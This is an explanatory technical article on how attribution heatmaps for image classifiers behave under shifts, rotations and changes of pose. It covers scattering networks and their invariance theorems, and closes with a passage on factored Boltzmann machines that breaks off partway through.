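# How image explanations behave when the image is shifted, rotated or re-posed

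## Heatmaps, transformations and what should change

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. An attribution map, or heatmap, is an array the size of the picture that rates how much each pixel or region contributed to one of those scores. People use heatmaps to check what a classifier based a prediction on, for instance whether the label "motorcycle" came from the motorcycle or from the road under it.

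When a photograph is rotated a little, the correct label stays the same, and the predicted label usually does too, but the heatmap can jump to another part of the picture. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, rotated photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, by larger and larger angles. The network's probability for the right label hardly changed, while the correlation between the new heatmap and the old one, rotated to match, fell steeply. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, show a case where shifting the photograph moves the marks from a motorcycle to the road. Very small changes are enough to alter a heatmap. When Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, turned a picture by 5° and moved it 20 pixels sideways and 8 vertically, two recent heatmap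 methods marked different features before and after.

Such a heatmap is sometimes wrong, but sometimes it correctly shows that the classifier now bases its decision on different features. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the scores are computed.

### How the common methods compute a heatmap

The oldest of these methods uses the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and that function's weights are the partial derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the colour channels if the image is in colour.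 A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot.

The gradient measures sensitivity, which can be zero even for a pixel that determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though only x could have produced the output of 1.

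Input times gradient multiplies each pixel's derivative by the pixel's value. For a linear classifier with no constant term, this splits the score exactly among the pixels. In the flat example, it still gives 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat stretch by looking at the whole way there. It needs a baseline x′, a reference image that stands for "nothing there", and for photographs this is usually a black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

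IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the distance from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input gets a score of 1, which is full credit. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line.

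Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works deeper inside a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells for the older networks VGG and AlexNet, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph.

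Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so that the total stays roughly the same all the way down to the pixels. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on these methods, write one common version as

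rⱼ = Σₖ [aⱼθⱼₖ / (ε + Σⱼ aⱼθⱼₖ)] rₖ

where aⱼ is the activation of the lower unit, θⱼₖ the weight that connects it to the upper unit k, and rₖ the relevance that k has to give away. The constant ε swallows some relevance where the contributions are weak or cancel out. Other versions use other rules for the division, often a different one for each kind of layer.

Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), modifies the gradient as it passes backward through the network. Most networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, and the ordinary gradient stops at any unit switched off this way. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative signal arriving from the layer above. The resulting maps are sharp and detailed, but Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph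 are nearly identical, which is a weakness in a method meant to explain one label.

Occlusion, which Selvaraju and colleagues credit to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), needs no gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time, classifies the image again and records how far the score drops. It is the most direct of these methods, but it is slow because each patch requires another run of the network. The result also depends on the size of the patch and what is used to cover it.

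### Invariance and equivariance

Let x be the image, T a transformation, Tx the transformed image, f the classifier's output and e the heatmap. The relevant transformations are nuisance transformations, changes such as a shift or a rotation that leave the correct label the same.

The classifier is invariant under T if transforming the image doesn't change its output, so f(Tx) = f(x). The heatmap is equivariant under T if it transforms the same way as the image, so e(Tx) = T e(x). This means that transforming the image and then computing the heatmap gives the same result as computing the heatmap and then transforming it.

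How a heatmap should change under a transformation T depends on whether T moves things in the image. If the dog was the evidence before a shift, the marks should move with it. Brightening the photograph leaves the dog in place, so the marks should stay where they are, e(Tx) = e(x), which is called invariance. Tětková and Hansen group their transformations this way, with brightness, hue and saturation in one group and rotation, translation and scaling in the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, cover both cases with one equation, e(Tx) = T′e(x), where T′ is the change that T should produce in the explanation. If T is a shift, T′ is the same shift, and if T changes the brightness, T′ leaves the explanation unchanged.

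A toy case makes this concrete. Take an "image" of four pixels arranged in a ring, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back in on the left. Let the classifier's output be the sum of the squared pixel values, and let x = (0, 3, 1, 0). Then f(x) = 9 + 1 = 10. The derivative of a square is twice the value, so the gradient is (0, 6, 2, 0). Now shift everything one place to the right:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
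|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 1) |
| Output f | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient | (0, 6, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 6, 2) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0, 9, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 9, 1) |

The output is invariant and both heatmaps are equivariant. Occluding single pixels with black gives the same numbers as integrated gradients here, because blacking out a pixel removes exactly its squared value from the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that such methods are equivariant under conditions on the baseline and the transformation.

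Doubling the brightness of the ring changes the image to (0, 6, 2, 0) and raises the output from 10 to 40. The gradient keeps the same pattern but doubles in size, to (0, 12, 4, 0). This is one reason to compare heatmaps by correlation, as Tětková and Hansen do, since correlation ignores overall scaling.

All of these requirements apply only while the prediction stays the same. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) also requires the heatmap to change if a transformation changes the classifier's answer. In its example, the classifier labels a transformed flamingo as an ibis, and Grad-CAM marks the bird differently, as required. *COSE* counts a prediction as unchanged when the classifier gives the same answer, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar require the output to be equal. This difference matters because a network's confidence in "flamingo" can fall from 95% to 55% without changing the label,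 and nobody should then expect its evidence to stay the same.

### Why a heatmap may fail to move

If the label stays the same but the heatmap doesn't follow the image, there are three possible reasons, and they call for quite different responses.

When an image is shifted, the classifier may use different evidence even if its output stays the same. For example, on the same ring of four pixels, we can replace the sum of squares with g(x) = 2x₂ + 6x₄, which uses only the second and fourth positions. The output is 6 for both (0, 3, 1, 0) and the shifted image (0, 0, 3, 1), but the whole score comes from the bright pixel before the shift and from the faint one after it. Input times gradient shows this change, giving (0, 6, 0, 0) before and (0, 0, 0, 6) after. A heatmap that shifted with the image would be (0, 0, 6, 0), which gives all the credit to a pixel that the classifier ignores.

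So real networks can give identical outputs without giving them for the same reasons. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) describes one way this can happen. Transforming an image typically changes which filters respond as well as where they respond, so moving the feature maps back into place does not restore the original ones. A rotated wheel, for example, may reach the later layers through an entirely different set of filters.

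Alternatively, the attribution method may add an artefact. The sum of squares is exactly invariant, but suppose we compute its integrated gradients with a poorly chosen baseline, (0, 1, 0, 0) instead of black. The heatmap of the original image is (0, 8, 1, 0). The heatmap of the shifted image should be (0, 0, 8, 1), but it is (0, −1, 9, 1). The second pixel of the shifted image is empty but gets a negative score, only because the baseline is bright there and did not shift with the image.

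If a classifier is exactly invariant to shifts, any failure of the heatmap to move with the image comes from the explanation method. Covering a patch and then shifting the image gives the same picture as shifting the image and then covering the moved patch, so every occlusion experiment must give the same result on both images, and what the classifier depends on has moved with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar show a photograph of a T-shirt for which such a network returns exactly the same probability before and after a shift, but the heatmap from Gradient Shap, a method that relies on a random baseline, changes. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), a contrived change to the input produced a much stranger artefact, with most of the tested methods displaying a cat as the explanation for a handwritten digit.

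Other artefacts come from the network's architecture. Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid divides an image 224 pixels wide into cells 16 pixels wide, so the map cannot exactly follow a shift of 8 pixels, which is half a cell. Vision transformers, networks that cut the image into square patches and let the patches exchange information through attention, have a similar grid at their input. Wróbel and colleagues trace grid-like patterns in heatmaps to the patches and to attention. They observe that these patterns are much the same from one image to the next, which suggests that the patterns will stay in place when an object moves.

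The last possibility is that the transformation did more than move the image's content. Rotating a square photograph pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves empty wedges. Tětková and Hansen filled these with black (other fillings made a negligible difference in preliminary trials) and compared heatmaps only where both versions showed the same part of the scene. This makes the comparison fair, although the network has still seen the wedges. Interpolation also changes the image, because a rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on the pixel grid and software has to mix neighbouring values. Shifting the ring by half a pixel, by averaging each pixel with its left neighbour, turns (0, 3, 1, 0) into (0, 1.5, 2, 0.5) and reduces the sum of squares from 10 to 6.5. The same shift turns both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) into four pixels of 0.5, so it cannot be undone. A heatmap that differs after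 such changes may still be right, because the picture itself is different.

When a heatmap changes after the image is transformed, the explanation is at fault only if the attribution method caused the change. If the classifier has switched to other evidence, the heatmap is correctly showing that switch, and any fix should be made to the classifier. If cropping or interpolation caused the change, the experiment needs to be fixed.

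Heatmaps alone make it hard to tell whether a change comes from the altered image, the model or the explanation method. Sundararajan and colleagues met the same problem when they tried to score attribution methods by experiment. Every test they could think of mixed up the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving method, so they turned to axioms. In the motorcycle example, Jiao and colleagues take the heatmap's jump to the road as a sign that the network had shifted to irrelevant background. They may be right, but the method could be at fault, because they used a gradient-based heatmap and they themselves doubt that such maps are faithful. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the inconsistency after a small turn and shift to the heatmap methods, but the network could also have used different evidence. Its patches are 16 pixels wide, so a shift of 20 and 8 pixels gives every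 patch new contents. Their own method marks the same features in both pictures, but part of that agreement is built in, because the method averages over small moves of the image.

### Changes of pose in three dimensions

Everything so far assumed that T exists, meaning that a rule gives the new position of each mark. For shifts on a ring or quarter turns of a square image, the rule only reorders the pixels, and another shift or turn undoes it. Transformations that can be combined and undone in this way form a symmetry group, which Crabbé and van der Schaar's definitions require.

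Turning the object itself, unlike shifting or rotating the image, changes which parts are visible. If a car is photographed from the front and then from the side, the grille and one headlamp disappear and the doors appear. The hidden headlamp's score can't be moved to any pixel in the new picture, and the old picture has no score for the doors. The change can't be reversed either, because the front view does not contain the side of the car. Even for the parts that remain visible, how far each one moves across the image depends on its distance from the camera, which an ordinary photograph does not record.

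The difficulty depends on the object and the size of the turn. A flat poster seen at an angle still has a usable map from old positions to new ones, apart from interpolation, and a face turned by two degrees very nearly has one. For a large turn of a three-dimensional object, though, the equation e(Tx) = T e(x) is meaningless because there is no T. A weaker test would compare the scores of the parts visible in both views, using a three-dimensional model or some other way of matching them. It is not clear that a classifier should pass even this test. If the grille was the best evidence from the front and is now out of sight, a good classifier should rely on the doors instead.

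### Faithfulness and how to test it

Equivariance is easy to obtain. A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly equivariant under any shift of the ring, but it carries no information. A heatmap that traced the outlines in the image would do nearly as well. Consistent with this, Tětková and Hansen found that guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods they tried but scored poorly on whether the areas it highlighted mattered to the network.

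The missing property is faithfulness, the degree to which a heatmap shows what the classifier's output depends on. Checking that the highlighted pixels lie on the object doesn't measure this. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the heatmap for a cabbage butterfly also highlights the leaf, which is correct if the network uses leaves to recognise butterflies. The usual tests therefore remove or add pixels in order of their heatmap scores and measure how the prediction changes.

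Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first. If the heatmap is right, the class probability should collapse early, so a small area under the probability curve is good. Insertion starts from an image without its content and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. Pixel flipping is similar to deletion. Tětková and Hansen's version turns pixels black one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and divides each new probability by the original one. The score is the area above the curve over the first 20% of pixels, averaged over many images.

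On the ring of four pixels, integrated gradients rank the bright pixel first. Blacking it out lowers the output from 10 to 1, and blacking out the next one lowers it to 0. If a heatmap ranked the faint pixel first and the bright one second, the output would fall to 9 and then to 0. If it ranked the two empty pixels first, the output would still be 10 after half the image was blacked out.

Sundararajan and colleagues make a well-known objection to these tests, which is that the score may fall whichever pixels are removed, simply because a photograph with a fifth of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the network's training data. Blacking out pixels also changes little when the object is already black, such as a black cat. The tests favour occlusion over the gradient methods too, because occlusion builds its heatmap from nearly the same measurement that the tests repeat.

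Even so, removal can help answer the question the heatmaps left open. A researcher can classify the shifted photograph once with only the road covered and once with only the motorcycle covered. If the score falls when the road is covered but hardly changes when the motorcycle is covered, the network has switched to relying on the road. If the reverse happens, the heatmap is wrong.

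## Scattering networks: invariance designed with wavelets

One reason a heatmap can jump when an image shifts is that the classifier has switched to other evidence. A classifier that is exactly invariant to shifts removes this cause. Scattering networks try to get this invariance from their mathematical design instead of from training. Their filters are wavelets, short wave-like patterns that the designer fixes in advance, and only a simple classifier at the end learns from data. Mallat (2011) developed the theory in *Group Invariant Scattering*, and Bruna and Mallat (2012) used it to build and test an image classifier in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*.

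The network turns an image x into a long list of numbers Φ(x), its features. Shifting the image should leave the features unchanged, and a small deformation, such as a different slant in handwriting, should change them only a little. Bruna and Mallat do not require complete invariance to deformations, because enough bending turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. The features must also keep enough detail to tell the classes apart, which rules out giving every image the same numbers.

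To make "only a little" exact, let τ(u) be the distance and direction in which the deformation moves the point u, and let L_τx be the deformed image. Bruna and Mallat require

‖Φ(L_τx) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ sup |∇τ(u)|

The double bars denote overall size (the square root of the sum of squares), C is a constant that must work for all images, and ∇τ is the rate at which the displacement changes across the image. If every point moves by the same amount, ∇τ is zero and the features cannot change, so the inequality includes invariance to shifts.

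### Why the Fourier transform fails

The Fourier transform offers one way to get shift invariance. It writes a signal as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a strength and a phase that sets where its crests fall. Shifting the signal changes only the phases, so the list of strengths, called the Fourier modulus, stays exactly the same.

Comparing signals by the strength of each frequency works badly when one is a stretched copy of the other. Suppose a signal has a component at frequency 200 that fills the narrow band from 199 to 201. A stretch that lowers every frequency by 5% moves this component to 190, well outside its old band. The two lists of strengths then have nothing in common there, although the signal has hardly changed. The shift is proportional to frequency, so a component at frequency 10 would move by only 0.5.

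In Mallat's general version, stretching by a fraction s changes the Fourier modulus of a wave of frequency ξ inside a smooth envelope θ by about s × |ξ| × ‖θ‖, as long as the old and new bands still overlap. For any constant C in the inequality above, a high enough frequency and a small enough stretch will violate it.

The Fourier modulus also discards too much information. Bruna and Mallat note that a single sharp spike and a chirp, a wave whose frequency keeps rising, have the same Fourier modulus, with equal strength at every frequency. Another approach is to shift every image until a landmark, such as its strongest filter response, sits at a fixed point. This keeps nearly all the information, but Bruna and Mallat prove that it is at least as unstable at high frequencies as the Fourier modulus.

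Wavelets avoid the problem because their bandwidth grows with their frequency. A wavelet filter centred on 200 might respond to everything between 150 and 250, so it still picks up a component that a 5% stretch moves from 200 to 190. One centred on 2,000 would respond from 1,500 to 2,500, which covers the larger move from 2,000 to 1,900 under the same stretch.

### Building the network

The first step filters the image x with one wavelet at many sizes and orientations. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet, a wave that fades out in all directions following a bell curve. Each combination λ of size and orientation gives one response map, written x ⋆ ψ_λ, where ψ_λ is the wavelet at that size and orientation.

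These maps are equivariant, since shifting the image shifts the maps. Averaging each map over all positions would make it invariant, but the average is always zero because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel. Mallat observes that every other linear invariant computed from the maps is also zero, so the network needs a non-linear step.

That step is the absolute value. Bruna and Mallat chose it because it is essentially the only operation that commutes with deformations, keeps the overall size of the signal and never increases the distance between two signals. Each Morlet wavelet is a pair of waves a quarter of a cycle apart, which form the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. Cotter and Kingsbury (2017) explain in *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* that this helps because a small shift moves strength from one wave of the pair to the other but hardly changes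 the absolute value, √(a² + b²), of the two responses a and b.

Next, the network averages the absolute values over a window about 2^J pixels wide. The designer chooses J, and a larger J gives more invariance but less information about position. Averaging also loses the arrangement of the responses inside the window. To recover some of that arrangement, the network filters the maps of absolute values with wavelets, then takes absolute values and averages again.

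A ring of eight pixels shows why the repetition matters. The simplest possible stand-in for a wavelet subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour. Here are two images, one with its bright pixels two places apart and one with them four places apart:

| | Two places apart | Four places apart |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute differences | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |
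| Their average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute differences of those | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Their average | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The second layer distinguishes the images, which the plain averages and the first layer cannot do. All the averages stay the same however far the ring turns.

In a real network, the second layer detects the beat between nearby frequencies. If waves at frequencies 200 and 190 both fall within one wavelet's band, the absolute value of that wavelet's response fluctuates at frequency 10, and a coarser wavelet in the next layer responds to this fluctuation.

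A sequence of wavelets p = (λ₁, …, λₘ) is called a path, and its scattering coefficient at position u is

S_J[p]x(u) = | … ||x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| … ⋆ ψ_λₘ| ⋆ φ_J (u)

The network filters x with the first wavelet, takes the absolute value, filters the result with the second wavelet, and so on. The last filter, φ_J, is the averaging window. An empty path gives the local average of the image.

Two layers are usually enough. Bruna and Mallat measured how much of the signal's energy (its sum of squares) each layer carried on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects. With the largest window they tried, the first layer carried 73%, the second 22% and the third under 4%. Cotter and Kingsbury use J = 4 and six orientations for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The output is a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 243 numbers at each: 3 colour averages, 24 first-layer coefficients and 216 second-layer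 coefficients.

### Mallat's theorems

The first result is that scattering is non-expansive, which means that it never pushes two images further apart:

‖S_J f − S_J h‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖

Here f and h are any two images and S_J f is the full set of coefficients for f. The proof goes one operation at a time. The wavelet transform preserves distances, and taking absolute values never increases them (3 and −2 are 5 apart, but their absolute values are only 1 apart). Repeating these steps therefore never increases distances either, so noise in the image changes the features by at most the size of the noise.

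Mallat also proves that for suitable wavelets ‖S_J f‖ = ‖f‖, so the transform preserves the image's energy. Each absolute value moves the energy of fine detail to lower frequencies, until the averaging window captures it. The image still cannot be rebuilt exactly from its coefficients, because small errors accumulate when inverting one layer after another. The Morlet wavelets used in the experiments meet Mallat's condition only approximately, and a single wavelet step can lose up to a quarter of the energy.

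Invariance to shifts holds in the limit of large windows. If L_c f is the image shifted by c, then

lim ‖S_J f − S_J L_c f‖ = 0 as J → ∞

With a fixed window, a scattering network's invariance to a shift depends on the shift's size relative to the window. A shift of 4 pixels is half of an 8-pixel window but only 1/32 of a 128-pixel one. A network with a small window is therefore approximately invariant only to shifts much smaller than that window.

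The main theorem is about deformations. For paths of fewer than m wavelets,

‖S_J L_τf − S_J f‖ ≤ C m ‖f‖ × [2^(−J) ‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞ max(log(‖Δτ‖∞ / ‖∇τ‖∞), 1) + ‖Hτ‖∞]

The terms in the bracket measure different aspects of the deformation:

- ‖τ‖∞ is the largest distance that any point moves, which counts for less when the window is larger.
- ‖∇τ‖∞ is the strongest local stretch, and the factor behind it grows slowly with ‖Δτ‖∞, the largest difference between the displacements of two points.
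- ‖Hτ‖∞ measures how abruptly the stretch itself varies. It is zero for a uniform stretch.

Stretching a 200-pixel signal by 5% about its centre moves its ends 5 pixels, and the local stretch is 0.05 everywhere. With an 8-pixel window, the first term is 5/8, or about 0.63, which is much larger than the stretch. With a 128-pixel window, it falls to about 0.04. The logarithm multiplies the stretch by log(10/0.05), about 5.3. Unlike the bound for the Fourier modulus, this bound does not depend on the frequencies in the signal.

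Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, found two problems with the theorem. Mallat assumes that the local stretch is at most ½, but for images his proof needs ¼. They also write the bound with J in place of the logarithm, and this form grows without limit as the window grows and invariance to shifts becomes complete. The second problem is less serious for photographs, because Mallat has a separate version without this growth for images of limited extent. Wiatowski and Bölcskei also proved related results for many other filters, including learned ones, so some stability comes from the layered structure rather than from wavelets in particular.

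The theorem gives no value for C, so it cannot predict how much the features of a given photograph will change. It also requires a smooth displacement between the two pictures, so it does not cover large turns of a three-dimensional object.

### Digits and textures in 2012

Bruna and Mallat tested the features on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with two simple classifiers. A support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary between the classes. The other, based on principal component analysis (PCA), fits a flat, low-dimensional space to each class and picks the class whose space lies closest. These were the error rates in per cent:

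| Training digits | Pixels, SVM | Windowed Fourier, SVM | Scattering, PCA | Scattering, SVM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 60,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The advantage over the learned network was largest with few examples, as expected if the learned network must learn from data what is built into the scattering network. The comparison with Fourier features bears more directly on the theory. Both representations are insensitive to small shifts, but scattering also tolerates deformations, and with all 60,000 digits it made about half as many errors. The best window was 8 pixels wide, about the farthest that strokes move between different people's versions of a digit.

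On a smaller set of digits from the US Postal Service, the scattering network's error was 2.3%, compared with 2.4% for the best earlier method. On randomly rotated MNIST digits, its error was 4.4%, half the 8.8% of a convolutional network. This scattering network had no built-in invariance to rotation, so the PCA classifier handled rotation by ignoring the directions in which rotated examples of a digit vary most.

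Textures suit the method even better, since position hardly matters in a picture of sandpaper. The CUReT database contains photographs of 61 materials under different lighting and from different angles. With 46 training images per material and a window as wide as the image, the method's classification error was 0.2%, compared with 1% for Fourier features and 17% for raw pixels. The second layer matters here too, since the error without it was 0.5%. In a separate demonstration, Bruna and Mallat showed that second-layer coefficients could separate two textures with the same Fourier spectrum, which first-layer coefficients could not.

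These were record results in 2012, but they did not carry over to photographs of objects. By 2017, according to Cotter and Kingsbury, scattering features with an SVM reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while a learned network reached 93%. Bruna and Mallat had expected this kind of difficulty, because two chairs differ in ways that no shift, rotation or small deformation explains. They suggested using scattering for the first two layers and learning the rest.

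### Rotations and learned layers

Rotating an image changes its scattering coefficients in an orderly way. After a quarter turn, the vertical wavelet detects what the horizontal wavelet detected before. The coefficients are equivariant (this literature often uses "covariant"), and rotating the image by the angle between neighbouring wavelets only reorders them.

The simplest way to make scattering coefficients invariant to rotation is to average them over orientations, but this loses information, just as averaging over positions does. Mallat instead applies the whole procedure again along the orientation axis, using wavelets, absolute values and averages over angles. His construction covers the compact Lie groups, a broad family of symmetry groups that includes rotations.

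*On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) gives rotation-invariant and rotation-equivariant versions of the scattering transform, with proofs of stability. *Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) instead builds invariants by comparing the image with a template at every shift and keeping the best match. Its deformation bound is the same as Mallat's but without the ‖Hτ‖∞ term.

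In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko followed Bruna and Mallat's suggestion about learned layers. They put three learned layers on top of scattering coefficients and did better on ImageNet than earlier methods that encode each image region separately. The later version, *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), reports the best results of its time with small training sets from CIFAR-10 and the similar STL-10 dataset, so here too fixed filters were most useful where data were scarce.

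Scattering is still in use in 2026, mostly in specialised roles. *Beyond classification* (2026) tests a hybrid on images of merging galaxies, which have no natural upright position. Scattering with J = 2 and eight orientations turns each colour channel of a 36 by 36 image into 81 maps of 9 by 9 cells, which learned convolutional layers then process. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses fixed wavelets throughout the network for all filters that combine neighbouring positions, and training adjusts only how the network mixes its channels. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) proposes scattering features as a baseline for methods that estimate how uncertain a prediction is.

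Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, use scattering to make a texture classifier easier to understand. Its parameters start at values that compute scattering coefficients exactly, so each has a known function. Training then adjusts them to real data but limits their total movement. A tighter limit preserves more of the original interpretation and lowers the guaranteed upper bound on the gap between errors on training data and on new data. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the trained network "roughly retains" the interpretation.

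### What this means for heatmaps

Knowing what every filter does is not enough to tell which pixels led to a prediction. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a study of solar panels in aerial photographs, calls scattering interpretable by design because its fixed filters extract known information. But a coefficient such as "fine vertical stripes, repeated at a coarser scale" describes a whole window. In Cotter and Kingsbury's network, each output cell represents 16 by 16 pixels, the same cell size as in Grad-CAM's grid for the older networks. In the texture experiments, the window covered the whole image, so the coefficients kept no information about position.

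A detailed heatmap must therefore get its positions from the maps before they are averaged. Wiatowski and Bölcskei describe each first-layer map |f ⋆ ψ_λ| as an image showing where f has edges of one size and orientation. In the first ring of eight pixels, the average is 0.5 wherever the bright pixels are, but the map (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) still shows where the differences occurred. If a classifier multiplies this average by 2, the score is 1 and each of the four positions contributes 0.25, and these contributions rotate with the ring.

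Little work seems to have been published on heatmaps for scattering networks. The closest is by Cotter and Kingsbury, who project single coefficients back to pixels. Their procedure spreads a coefficient over its window, restores the phases that the network discarded when it took absolute values, and runs the wavelet transform in reverse. They applied it to the nine ImageNet validation images that activated each coefficient most strongly.

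First-layer coefficients responded to edges, much like the first layer of a learned network. Many second-layer coefficients responded to checkerboards and ripples, whereas the second stage of VGG, a learned network, also responded to corners, crosses and curves. Cotter and Kingsbury suspected that this difference explains the gap on CIFAR-10. They proposed filters across orientations that respond to corners, but had not yet tested them in a classifier.

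Cotter and Kingsbury's pictures show what a coefficient responds to, but not why a classifier chose a label. One could get closer to a heatmap by starting from all coefficients at once, each multiplied by its weight in the classifier. But the procedure saves only the phases, which determine where the crests of a wave fall but not which part of the window responded strongly, so a heatmap would also require saving the absolute values. This is an inference from how the procedure works, and they did not test it.

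Others have used wavelets in the heatmap instead of the classifier. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) scores the input's wavelet coefficients rather than its pixels, so an explanation can separate coarse shapes from fine texture. This describes the evidence in more detail but does not make the classifier invariant.

Mallat's theorems do not guarantee stable heatmaps either, because they limit how much the features change but not how much their derivatives change. For example, if the score is the average absolute difference between neighboring pixels on the ring, the image (0, 1, 1.1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.275, and input times gradient assigns all of it to the third pixel. The image (0, 1.1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) also scores 0.275, but input times gradient assigns all of it to the second pixel. Changing two pixels by 0.1 each moves the entire heatmap because the difference between them changes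 sign. The same can happen with real wavelets wherever a response is close to zero.

Occlusion is safer here because its scores are differences between outputs and involve no derivatives. With a linear classifier on top of the non-expansive features, each output changes by at most the size of the change in the image times the size of the classifier's weights. The occlusion score can change by at most twice that. In the example, covering the brighter of the two pixels lowers the output by 0.025 and covering the other doesn't change it, so swapping them changes each occlusion score by only 0.025. The scores are this small because either pixel alone is almost enough to produce the full output. None of the works above measured this difference between gradient and occlusion heatmaps on a real scattering network, but it follows from the formulas.

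## Factored Boltzmann machines: learning the transformation itself

Scattering networks become insensitive to shifts by averaging over positions, which discards information about where things were. Another approach keeps that information in separate variables. In *Learning to Represent Spatial Transformations with Factored Higher-Order Boltzmann Machines*, Memisevic and Hinton (2010) built a model that takes two images x and y, such as neighbouring frames of a video, and estimates the transformation that turned x into y. The model learns transformations such as shifts and rotations from pairs of images, without having them programmed in.

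### Multiplying the two images

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a probabilistic network with two layers of on-off units. The visible units hold the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden units hold features. Weighted connections run between the layers but not within them. The weights assign an energy to every combination of pixels and hidden states, and lower-energy combinations are more probable. The probability that a hidden unit is on is σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), where a is the sum of its weights from the pixels that are on, plus a constant called the bias. The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability.

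This machine describes a single image. Feeding it two images side by side doesn't help much, as Memisevic (2012), in *Learning to relate images*, explains. A hidden unit would add the evidence from x to the evidence from y, so a strong response to x alone could switch it on regardless of the transformation. Evidence for a transformation is a coincidence, such as pixel 2 being on in x and pixel 3 being on in y, and detecting a coincidence takes a product. An earlier model by Memisevic and Hinton, from 2007, therefore used this energy:

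−E(y, h; x) = Σᵢⱼₖ wᵢⱼₖ xᵢ yⱼ hₖ + Σₖ βₖ hₖ + Σⱼ γⱼ yⱼ

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are pixels of the two images, hₖ is a hidden unit, and βₖ and γⱼ are biases. The probability of y and h given x is proportional to e^(−E). A large positive weight wᵢⱼₖ means hidden unit k is likely to be on when pixel i is on in the first image and pixel j is on in the second.

Take the ring of four pixels again, with four hidden units, one for each possible shift. Give each unit a weight of 4 for every pair of positions that its shift connects, a weight of 0 for all other pairs, and a bias of −6. If x = (1, 1, 0, 0) and y = (0, 1, 1, 0), the hidden units respond as follows:

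| Shift to the right | Matching pairs of pixels | Input to the unit | Probability of being on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

Inferring the transformation from two images takes a single pass, because the hidden units do not depend on each other once both images are known.

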